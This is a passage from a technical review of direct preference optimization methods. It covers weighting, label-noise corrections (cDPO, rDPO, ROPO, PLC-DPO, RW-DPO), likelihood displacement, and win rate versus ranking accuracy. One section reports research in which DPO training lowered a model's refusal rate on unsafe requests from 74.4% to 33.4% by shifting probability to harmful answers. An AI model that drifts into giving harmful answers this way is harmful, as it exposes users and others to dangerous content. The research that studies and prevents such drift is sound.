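For a pair with an average difference and $\lambda=1$, this is two thirds, as if a third of raters had disagreed. For a near-tie it is close to one half. In the example, this version gives the important pair a net weight of 1.0 and the badly misranked near-tie 0.85. The near-tie still gets a strong push, but only until the two solutions are about equally probable.

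On the orienteering problem, which asks for the most rewarding route within a travel budget, the method barely beat unweighted training on instances of the size used for training, with an average reward of 33.29 against 33.26. On instances five times larger, it fell 7.7% short of a standard solver, while unweighted training fell 56.0% short. Weighting made little difference at that size on the stochastic prize-collecting travelling salesperson problem, where costs were 27.7% above the best result in the comparison with weighting and 27.4% above it without. Texts have no exact reward, so for language models the size of a preference has to come from human ratings, an AI judge or a reward model.

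Amini, Vieira and Cotterell's DPO with an offset (2024), or ODPO, brings such information into a language model's loss. It subtracts an amount $\Delta_r$, based on the difference in external reward scores, from the DPO margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\Delta_r)$$

The pair weight becomes $\sigma(\Delta_r-m)$. At the first step, a strong preference with an offset of 3 has a weight of 0.95, and it keeps more than half of the maximum weight until its margin passes 3. A near-tie with no offset starts at 0.50. But the offset doesn't reduce the weight of a badly misranked near-tie, which is still 0.98 at a margin of −4, the same as in DPO.

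### A comparison on human preference strengths

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared several of these methods on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human raters recorded which response they preferred and how strongly. At each model size, every method started from the same Llama model and trained its final policy for 150 updates. A reward model then compared each policy's answers to 800 prompts with those of a DPO model. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

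| Method | Win rate against DPO, 1B model | Win rate against DPO, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a margin proportional to rated strength | 50.6% [47.2, 53.9] | 54.8% [51.4, 58.2] |
| ODPO | 51.4% [47.9, 54.8] | 52.8% [49.4, 56.2] |
| SimPO | 51.2% [47.7, 54.8] | 58.9% [55.6, 62.4] |
| Khorasani and colleagues' method | 61.5% [58.1, 64.8] | 65.3% [62.0, 68.6] |

Strength alone made little difference. Only one of the four results for the first two methods has an interval that excludes 50%. SimPO, which ignores strength, did about as well on the small model and better on the large one.

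The method in the last row combines three changes. It divides each response's log-ratio by its length, subtracts a margin proportional to the rated strength, and divides the result by a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt. Writing $d$ for the result before the last division, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d/q)$ and the pair weight is

$$\frac{1}{q}\,\sigma(-d/q)$$

| Scale $q$ | Weight at $d=-4$ | Weight at $d=4$ |
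|---|---|---|
| ½ | 2.00 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

A large scale moves weight from pairs far below their margin to pairs above it, as FocalPO does. A small scale does the reverse. The method can therefore push harder on misranked pairs for some prompts and less for others.

To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. They score every pair with the pilot that was not trained on its prompt, then fit a small network that predicts $q$ from the prompt. Prompts on which the pilots fall short of the strength margin tend to get a larger scale, so training pushes the final model less on them.

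With the scale fixed at 1, the 8B model's win rate against DPO dropped from 65.3% to 56.6%. The version with the learned scale won 57.7% of direct comparisons with the fixed-scale version. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% with the learned scale and 17.8% without it. SimPO scored 15.3%, below DPO's 16.4%, so its advantage over DPO depended on the judge or the prompts.

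This is evidence for pushing less where other models also fail, but it comes from one random seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. The equal budget of 150 updates does not include the computation for the five pilots. Khorasani and colleagues also tuned their own method on a development set but say they did not exhaustively retune the baselines. One baseline, β-DPO, won only 9% of comparisons on the 8B model and gave answers more than twice as long as DPO's, which suggests that its settings were a poor fit. The baselines did not include FocalPO or AMaPO.

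## When the label is wrong and the model is right

FocalPO gives misranked pairs slightly less weight than DPO does and AMaPO gives them more, but both assume the label is correct. Sometimes the label is wrong, and DPO gives the most weight to the pairs where this is most likely.

Suppose raters split 88 to 12 on every pair, which corresponds to a true reward difference of 2, and the policy has learned this exactly. Now reverse a random 20% of the labels. (Papers on label noise call these labels flipped, which has nothing to do with a flip in likelihood order.) With a reversal rate of $\varepsilon$, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular label is one of the reversed ones:

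$$\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}-m\Big)$$

If 20% of labels are reversed at random ($\varepsilon=0.2$) and the model's preference probabilities are correct, a label has a 65% chance of being wrong at a margin of −2 and a 3% chance at a margin of 2. The DPO weights at those margins are 0.88 and 0.12, so if every pair has one of these two margins, the reversed labels supply 48% of the total weight. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) raises this objection, calling DPO's weighting aggressive and risky when labels may be wrong.

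### How many labels are wrong

Most published error rates are disagreement rates, such as the roughly 37% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. It also reports that in MultiPref, which has several human judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs, annotators were unanimous on 42% of the pairs and split on 46%. On the other 12%, the most common verdict was a tie. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, whether the annotators are people or language models.

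When the reward model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. If the model errs on 15% of the UltraFeedback pairs, independently of the labels, the two would disagree on 22.9% of pairs even if only 11% of the labels were wrong.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimate the rate without a second judge. They train a model on the noisy pairs and take $p=\sigma(m)$, the probability it ends up giving to each label. At their default setting the estimate reduces to

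$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}(p)\,\operatorname{avg}(p^2)}{\operatorname{avg}(p^3)}$$

If $p$ is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every reversed one, this estimate equals the share of reversed labels. For HH-RLHF it is about 25%. But ambiguous pairs also raise the estimate. A dataset with no reversed labels, where $p$ is 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.5 for the other half, would still give an estimate of 15%. When Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset of movie reviews, the estimate was 24% at the default setting and 44% at another. The 25% for HH-RLHF is therefore a rough measure of how many labels fit the model badly, and some of those labels will be correct.

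### Correcting for a known error rate

The simplest model of label noise reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, the share of labels favouring it becomes $\alpha+(1-2\alpha)\varepsilon$. This share is closer to one half than $\alpha$ is, but on the same side, so DPO's ideal optimum still orders the rewards correctly.

The likelihood order is more fragile. At $\beta=0.1$, the example pair flips at the ideal optimum only if more than 88% of labels favour $y_w$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, only 80% of labels favour $y_w$ even when raters unanimously prefer it, so random noise is enough to keep this pair misranked.

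Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing. It mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Its slope is $-(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the pair weight is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look instead for a loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over the noise equals the DPO loss on the correct label. It has to satisfy

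$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m)=\ell(m)$$

and the same equation with $m$ replaced by $-m$. Multiply the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, subtract, and the result is the rDPO loss:

$$\hat\ell(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Its pair weight is $\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the weights are:

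| Loss | $m=-4$ | $-2$ | $0$ | $2$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Each correction shifts every pair by the same amount, so neither singles out the wrong labels. On a pair with a reversed label, rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on the correct labels, which are in the majority, to outweigh this.

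The two shifts have opposite effects on the ideal optimum. If raters are unanimous and $\varepsilon=0.2$, DPO fits an agreement of 80%. rDPO restores it to 100%, while cDPO lowers it to 68%, in effect applying the noise a second time. With a single label per pair, cDPO stops increasing the margin at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\approx1.4$, below the 2 that the example pair needs to flip. The rDPO weight never drops below 0.33, so the loss on a single label can fall without limit, much as in unlikelihood training.

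Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO with clean labels. However, their error bound implies that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels reversed. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. Developers also have to guess $\varepsilon$ or tune it by cross-validation.

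### Discounting pairs the model contradicts

A method that treats pairs differently has to use the model's own margins to judge the labels, so it has no evidence about them at the first training step.

Liang and colleagues use a loss with the pair weight

$$\frac{4a}{(1+a)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+a\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

where the constant $a\ge1$ sets how cautious the loss is. With $a=10$, the weight is 0.99 at a margin of zero, 0.64 at −2 and 0.38 at −4. Training alternates with a filtering step that drops a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss. ROPO can ignore a label this way but never reverses one. With 40% artificial noise, its win rate fell by at most 4%. Filtering is costly when the labels are good, though. In tests by Cho and colleagues on Nectar, a comparatively clean dataset, ROPO won only 26% of comparisons with DPO.

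Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO goes further and lets a pair's influence fall to zero as the model contradicts its label more strongly. Statisticians call such a loss *redescending*. In the theory, a pair's influence is proportional to $\sigma(m)^\gamma\sigma(-m)$, and the approximation they train with multiplies this by another $\sigma(-m)$. At their default of $\gamma=2$, pairs with $m=-2$ and $m=2$ therefore get the same weight, 18% of the weight at $m=0$.

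They prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and one other variant are not redescending, and they conclude that no existing alignment method is redescending. But at $\gamma=1$ their loss is $-2p+p^2=(1-p)^2-1$, which is the Savage loss minus a constant, and Tang and colleagues had already listed the Savage loss among possible preference losses in 2024.

Hölder-DPO identified artificially reversed labels almost perfectly on Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF. This was an easy test, because GPT-4 had written the preferred answers and a model can learn to recognise them by style. On the original HH-RLHF, removing the pairs that Hölder-DPO marked as wrong raised the win rate of every method tested. The improvement doesn't prove that those labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues also improved DPO by leaving out difficult pairs, but reversing the labels of the hardest pairs did not help.

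### PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues sort pairs into three states during training: clean, reversed and tied. PLC stands for posterior label correction. The method standardises each margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, then turns the result $z$ into three scores:

$$\frac{z}{\tau_1}\ \text{(clean)},\qquad -\frac{z}{\tau_1}\ \text{(reversed)},\qquad -\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}\ \text{(tied)}$$

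Each score also includes a constant for how common the state is at the outset. A softmax converts the scores into shares $q_c$, $q_r$ and $q_t$ that add up to 1, and these weight three losses:

$$q_c\,\ell(m)+q_r\,\ell(-m)+q_t\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The last term pulls the margin of a tied pair towards zero. PLC-DPO blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture's share grows with the largest of the three $q$ values, up to 85% in the default recipe. For the first 7% of training, PLC-DPO uses only the ordinary DPO loss.

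Because PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, it can push against a label that matches the model's own ranking, which the name "label correction" doesn't suggest. Once training has raised most margins, a pair with a small positive margin has a negative $z$. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 1 and the three states start out equally common. In the default recipe, a pair with a margin of 0.5 then gets a $q_r$ of 0.70 and a net weight of −0.09, where DPO would give it 0.38.

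The routing figures suggest that this happens often. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Cho and colleagues reversed the labels of hard pairs. When they reversed 5% of labels, "reversed" was the most probable state for 26% of all pairs. When they reversed 30%, it was the most probable state for half of them. A pair with a reversed label got a higher $q_r$ than another pair 29% of the time at the 5% rate and 59% of the time at the 30% rate, where chance is 50%. When 20% of labels were reversed at random instead, the figure was 73%, so the margins do carry information about that kind of error.

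PLC-DPO nevertheless produces good win rates. On UltraFeedback without added noise, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model won an average of 59% of comparisons against DPO across four benchmarks. Its win rate was 52% without the reversed state and 49% without the warm-up and the confidence-based blending.

### RW-DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label passes on the true preference and not its opposite. The probability of the observed label is then

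$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

Taking the negative logarithm and differentiating gives the pair weight:

$$\frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

At $w=1$ this is the DPO weight, at $w=\tfrac12$ the pair has no effect, and below one half training pushes against the label. For a pair at a margin of −2:

| Reliability $w$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
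| Pair weight | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.12 |

If $w$ were unconstrained, training would treat every label the model had not yet learned as an error. RW-DPO therefore penalizes any $w$ below 1. The penalty rises steeply enough as $w$ first drops below 1 that $w$ stays at exactly 1 when a label matches the model's preference or conflicts with it only mildly. It then levels off, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. The method alternates between updating the reliabilities by a formula and training the policy with the resulting weights.

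RW-DPO measures how strongly the model's ranking conflicts with a label by dividing the margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins. Unlike PLC-DPO, it doesn't subtract the mean, so a label that matches the model's ranking always keeps full weight. In the language-model experiments, a pair lost reliability only if its scaled margin was below −0.85. The settings in those experiments also kept $w$ from falling below about 0.54, so RW-DPO discounted labels but never reversed one.

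Luo and colleagues describe the correction as light because $1-w$ averaged only 3–5% over all pairs, but it is severe for the pairs it affects. A pair two units below zero gets $w\approx0.64$, which cuts its weight to at most 27% of what DPO would give it, and to 8% at a margin of −2.

### How much one label can reveal

Even with a perfect model, a single label says little about whether someone reversed it. Let $d$ be the true reward difference between two responses A and B, positive if A is better. An unreversed label favours A with probability $\sigma(d)$, and a reversed one with probability $\sigma(-d)$. A judge who knows $d$ can do no better than to call the label reversed when it contradicts the sign of $d$. If reversed and unreversed labels are equally common, Luo and colleagues show that this judge errs with probability

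$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by $d$, the probability that a rater prefers the lower-reward one is $1/(1+e^d)$, which is 27% at $d=1$, 12% at $d=2$ and 1.8% at $d=4$. Errors in identifying reversed labels are unavoidable because a rater with a sincere minority opinion produces the same label as a careless one. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires every difference to be around $\log n$ or larger. For 60,000 pairs, $\log n$ is about 11, so no more than about one rater in 60,000 could dissent on any pair.

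Reversed labels are usually the minority, which makes flags less reliable. If 20% of labels are reversed and $d=2$ throughout, the perfect judge finds 88% of the reversed labels, but only 65% of its flags are correct.

The limit matters less for training than it might seem. A judge who knows $d$ already knows which response most people prefer and doesn't need the label. In practice, though, a model has to estimate $d$ from the same labels it is supposed to check.

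### The test with reversed labels

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. The win rates are averages over three seeds. The last two columns give the share of reversed labels that RW-DPO flagged ($w<1$) and the share of its flags that were right.

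| Labels reversed | DPO | rDPO | cDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Reversals flagged | Flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 31% | 24% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 36.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 31% | 40% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 50% |

DPO's win rate dropped by more than 11 points as noise rose from 10% to 30%, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed near 54%. Giving rDPO the exact error rate helped only partly, and cDPO did worse than no correction.

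RW-DPO's flags are too inaccurate for label cleaning alone to explain this. At 30% noise, deleting every flagged pair would still leave 26% of the remaining labels reversed. Based on DPO's results at 20% and 30% noise, training on the remaining pairs should give a win rate of about 38%, not 55%.

PLC-DPO's result supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues found that its correction was no stronger for reversed labels than for others, yet it matched RW-DPO. However, they computed the correction from the finished model, which may have already learned many of the reversed labels. Their comparison therefore probably understates how well PLC-DPO targeted reversed labels earlier in training.

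Part of RW-DPO's gain over DPO is independent of the added noise. After one epoch without any reversed labels, RW-DPO scored 48.8% and DPO 37.8%. With 30% of the labels reversed, RW-DPO's lead shrank from 11 points to 5, although a method that works by finding reversed labels should gain a larger lead when there are more of them. In the second epoch, the lead did grow with the noise.

One possible explanation is that contradicted pairs push the policy against the rest of the data, so discounting them simply lets it move faster. A second epoch raised plain DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%, so its training was far from finished after one. A fair test would give plain DPO a smaller $\beta$, a higher learning rate or more steps. The judge's win rates are also not corrected for length.

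The methods may also correct real errors in UltraFeedback. The judge appears to be the same reward model whose scores contradicted 22.9% of the original labels in the test by Cho and colleagues, and PLC-DPO's $q_r$ predicted those contradictions fairly well. A method that discounts labels that conflict with the judge's scores would gain even at 0% noise. But on held-out pairs with the original labels, RW-DPO's preference accuracy fell from 65.1% to 61.2% as the noise increased, and it was lower than DPO's at every noise level.

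Cho and colleagues provide the best evidence that noise itself matters. On Nectar and a second comparatively clean dataset, PLC-DPO won 50% and 51% of comparisons with DPO. After they reversed 30% of the labels, PLC-DPO won 72% and 70% against DPO trained on the same noisy data. ROPO, which never reverses a label, won 69% on both, so ignoring bad labels seems to bring most of the benefit.

### Random reversals and real errors

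All of these experiments reverse labels at random, which produces many errors on pairs where one response is obviously better. Real annotators also make such errors, for instance by clicking the wrong button, and these are the easiest to find. In a simulation where only clear-cut pairs had reversed labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the reversals, and 91% of its flags were correct.

Random reversals also damage rankings less than other kinds of reversal do. Luo and colleagues simulated a linear reward with known parameters and measured the angle between the true and learned parameter directions, because the learned direction determines how a model ranks pairs. With random reversals, the angle was 0.383 for DPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO. RW-DPO reduced relative error much more, from 0.632 to 0.381, but almost entirely by estimating the size of the rewards better.

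Errors with a shared cause are worse. If raters reward length or a confident tone, a model trained on their labels learns to do the same. Its margins then match the wrong labels and conflict with the right ones, so any method that relies on those margins discounts correctly labeled pairs. When the simulation tied reversals to an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, the angle rose to 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, against 0.153 for a model trained on the correct labels. With 40% of labels reversed in this way, no method recovered the true direction. Luo and colleagues note that if such errors have distorted the initial DPO fit, RW-DPO can stay close to it.

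Many suspicious labels in real data may not be reversed. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the HH-RLHF pairs that their method had marked as wrong, they repeatedly found harmful requests where both responses supplied the information when the model should have refused. Raters had ranked such pairs inconsistently. Reversing the label would still teach the model to prefer one harmful answer to another, so a weight near zero is better for these pairs.

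## Whether correcting the order improves the model

Clean labels make the order of the training pairs more reliable, but users see only the text the model writes. Higher ranking accuracy is therefore worth pursuing only if it comes with better text.

Correcting the order of a misranked pair may not improve the model, because the pair covers only two of the texts the model could produce. Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%. It ranks the pair correctly, but the quality of its output depends almost entirely on the answers that make up the other 97%. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a strong classifier of preference pairs could maximise ranking accuracy and still write badly.

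*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares online and offline training of 770-million-parameter models with IPO's squared loss. Offline training used a fixed dataset of pairs. In online training, the current policy wrote both responses, and a preference model trained on the same dataset labelled them. The online policies won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model, but they classified about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the offline policies reached 60–70%. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The classifier subtracts the starting model's log-probabilities, so these figures measure reward accuracy and don't show how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher likelihood.

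### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues compared win rate with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher likelihood. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF for one epoch and measured both at successive checkpoints. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling when win rate declined, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have missed the one with the highest win rate.

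The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give exact figures, so the size of the decline is hard to judge. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could be chance.

The second experiment scales the reference gap in the DPO margin by a constant $\gamma$:

$$m_\gamma=\beta\,(s+\gamma c)$$

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs at each of nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2, where $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model and $\gamma=1$ is ordinary DPO. They then compared the best model from each run. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only for $\gamma\ge1.25$.

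They interpret a larger $\gamma$ as a stronger influence of the reference model. The table shows what that means at $\beta=0.1$ for the example pair, which starts at $s=-20$, and for a pair that starts with a correct lead of 20.

| $\gamma$ | First-step weight, misranked pair | First-step weight, correct pair | Misranked pair's ideal $s$ with 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.9 |
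| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −6.1 |
| 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | −11.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −26.1 |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, the loss pushes harder early in training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At $\gamma=2$, the ideal optimum for the example pair is even further in the wrong direction than the reference model. The two measures therefore agreed at the settings where the loss does least to correct misranked pairs. This weakens the case for using ranking accuracy as a target, although the result comes from one model and one dataset.

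Chen and colleagues speculate that a policy far from the reference model loses writing ability acquired in pretraining when the loss keeps widening its margins. They did not test this explanation.

### When both responses lose probability

A pair's margin can grow even while both responses become less probable. Probabilities add up to 1, so other text must then become more probable, and the preference loss doesn't depend on what that text is.

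In early 2024, several groups noticed that the average log-probability of the preferred responses was falling along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the text that gains probability is as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if that text is much worse.

To rule out complications such as long responses and competing pairs, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

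This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The score of a token $z$ is the inner product of its vector $W_z$ with the network's internal state $h$. The log-odds of the preferred token $w$ over the rejected token $l$ are therefore $(W_w-W_l)\cdot h$, so training moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way. If the two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference, including the meaning that made the preferred answer right.

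Take made-up vectors in which the first coordinate stands for negation and the second for brevity: $(1,1)$ for "No", $(1.2,0)$ for "Never" and $(-1,1)$ for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-0.2,1)$. If training moves $h$ by ten times that amount, the changes are:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +8.0 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | −2.4 | 5% | about 0% |
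| Yes | +12.0 | 10% | 87% |

The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 10.4, which is a DPO margin of only about 1 at $\beta=0.1$. The pair's ranking has improved by every measure, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. To find the pairs responsible, they add up a response's internal states over its tokens to get a vector $H$ and score each pair by

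$$H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that a pair's two responses are similar, which fits the earlier account of gradient entanglement. Leaving out the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

Displacement remains common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that far fewer preferred and rejected responses had a high likelihood after DPO than before. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO, then fell markedly after step 1,000.

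Recent papers propose causes of displacement other than similar pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of its paraphrases. It suggests that such spillover between related responses causes displacement when a model trains on many pairs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the decline in log-probability to a few outlier tokens. If so, a large fall in a response's total log-probability need not mean that tokens throughout the response have become much less likely.

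A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always bad. The preferred response in a public dataset may be worse than what the policy would write itself, in which case the policy should move away from both responses in the pair. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred responses lost probability in all their experiments, and lost the most in offline training, yet the offline policies still improved at first.

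Displacement is less likely to be benign in mathematics, because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct wrong solutions by Qwen3 8B with as few edits as possible, which gave 4,000 pairs. They looked at the implicit rewards of the corrected and wrong solutions separately. Late in DPO training, the reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing while that of the wrong ones fell steeply. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks went from 46.8% to 46.9%.

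Their remedy judges each response separately:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w)-\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

If the preferred response has an implicit reward of −1 and the rejected one −5, the margin is 4, so DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.02. The separate loss still pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.73. Using the separate loss raised average accuracy to 51.5%, and a version with an adjustable threshold reached 52.1%.

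Lin and Han's experiment shows that a model can learn to separate right solutions from wrong ones without solving more problems. But their conclusion that relative ranking is insufficient for reasoning is too strong. In their own tests, DPO raised accuracy on the game Connect 4 from 10.9% to 31.8%. The DPO stage in *Olmo 3* also raised the model's score on competition mathematics.

### Win rate as the yardstick

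If ranking can improve without better writing, the obvious alternative is to measure the writing. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath argue that this is the only sound choice. They prove that an evaluation which respects both raters' preferences and how often each response occurs must be a form of win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_0}\big[\Pr(y\succ y')\big]$$

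Here $\pi_0$ is a fixed comparison model. Ranking accuracy on a dataset doesn't meet the requirement because it counts every pair equally, no matter how often the policy generates its responses.

A lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate either, even with responses drawn from the current policy. The loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict the raters' preferences, so a policy can have a low loss by correctly predicting that its own answer will lose. In one of Zhang and Ranganath's counterexamples, a policy with a loss of 0.51 has a win rate of 54%, while another with a loss of 0.78 has a win rate of 67%.

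The mismatch appears in a case with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, and $\beta=1$. The expected DPO loss is then lowest when the policy generates A 70% of the time.

| Probability of A | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.61 | 54% |
| 95% | 0.93 | 59% |

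This mismatch is partly deliberate. RLHF has the same optimum, because its KL penalty also keeps the policy from always writing A. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a three-response example that is harder to justify, in which minimising the DPO loss lowered the policy's average reward.

Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimise win rate directly often underperform in practice because they are harder to optimise. A more modest option is to train with DPO and choose the checkpoint by win rate.

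The theorem concerns the raters' preferences, but most published win rates come from an AI judge, whose preferences can differ from theirs. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that win rate also varies with the decoding settings, so it reports the difference in log-probability on human-labelled pairs as a deterministic check. Deng and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy for tracking training because win rates take more resources to measure. Ranking accuracy requires only a forward pass over existing text, with no generation or judge.

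Deng and colleagues add that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. They cite Chen and colleagues, who measured distance in the model's weights rather than KL divergence. Ranking accuracy is a sensible diagnostic within that range, but the accuracy curve doesn't show where the range ends. In Deng and colleagues' own test of batch size, accuracy on hard pairs rose while the win rate fell. A developer who relies on ranking accuracy therefore still needs to measure the win rate occasionally to check whether the accuracy can be trusted.

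### Pairs sampled from the current model

The two goals should conflict less when the policy writes both responses itself, since training then shifts probability between texts the model does produce. At the first step, the agreement is exact. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be independent samples from the policy, let $p$ be the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. Every pair has a DPO weight of one half, so the average gradient of the loss is

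$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2p-1)(g_1-g_2)\big]=-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[p\,g_1\big]$$

The equality holds because the two samples are interchangeable and the average of $g_1$ over the policy's own samples is zero. Since $\mathbb{E}[p\,g_1]$ is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, the first step is in the direction that increases win rate fastest. If the responses come from another source, the average of $g_1$ is no longer zero and the argument fails. The argument also weakens as training continues, because margins move away from zero and old samples no longer represent the policy. Drawing new samples and updating the reference model restores the starting conditions.

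Tang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new model on them in random order. On three of the four datasets, most of the online advantage disappeared, even though the responses were the same. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so they only need to come from a roughly current version of the model. The quality of the responses mattered less than how close they were to the starting model's own. Pairs written by the finished online policy, which was much better than the starting model, barely helped a new offline run, while pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

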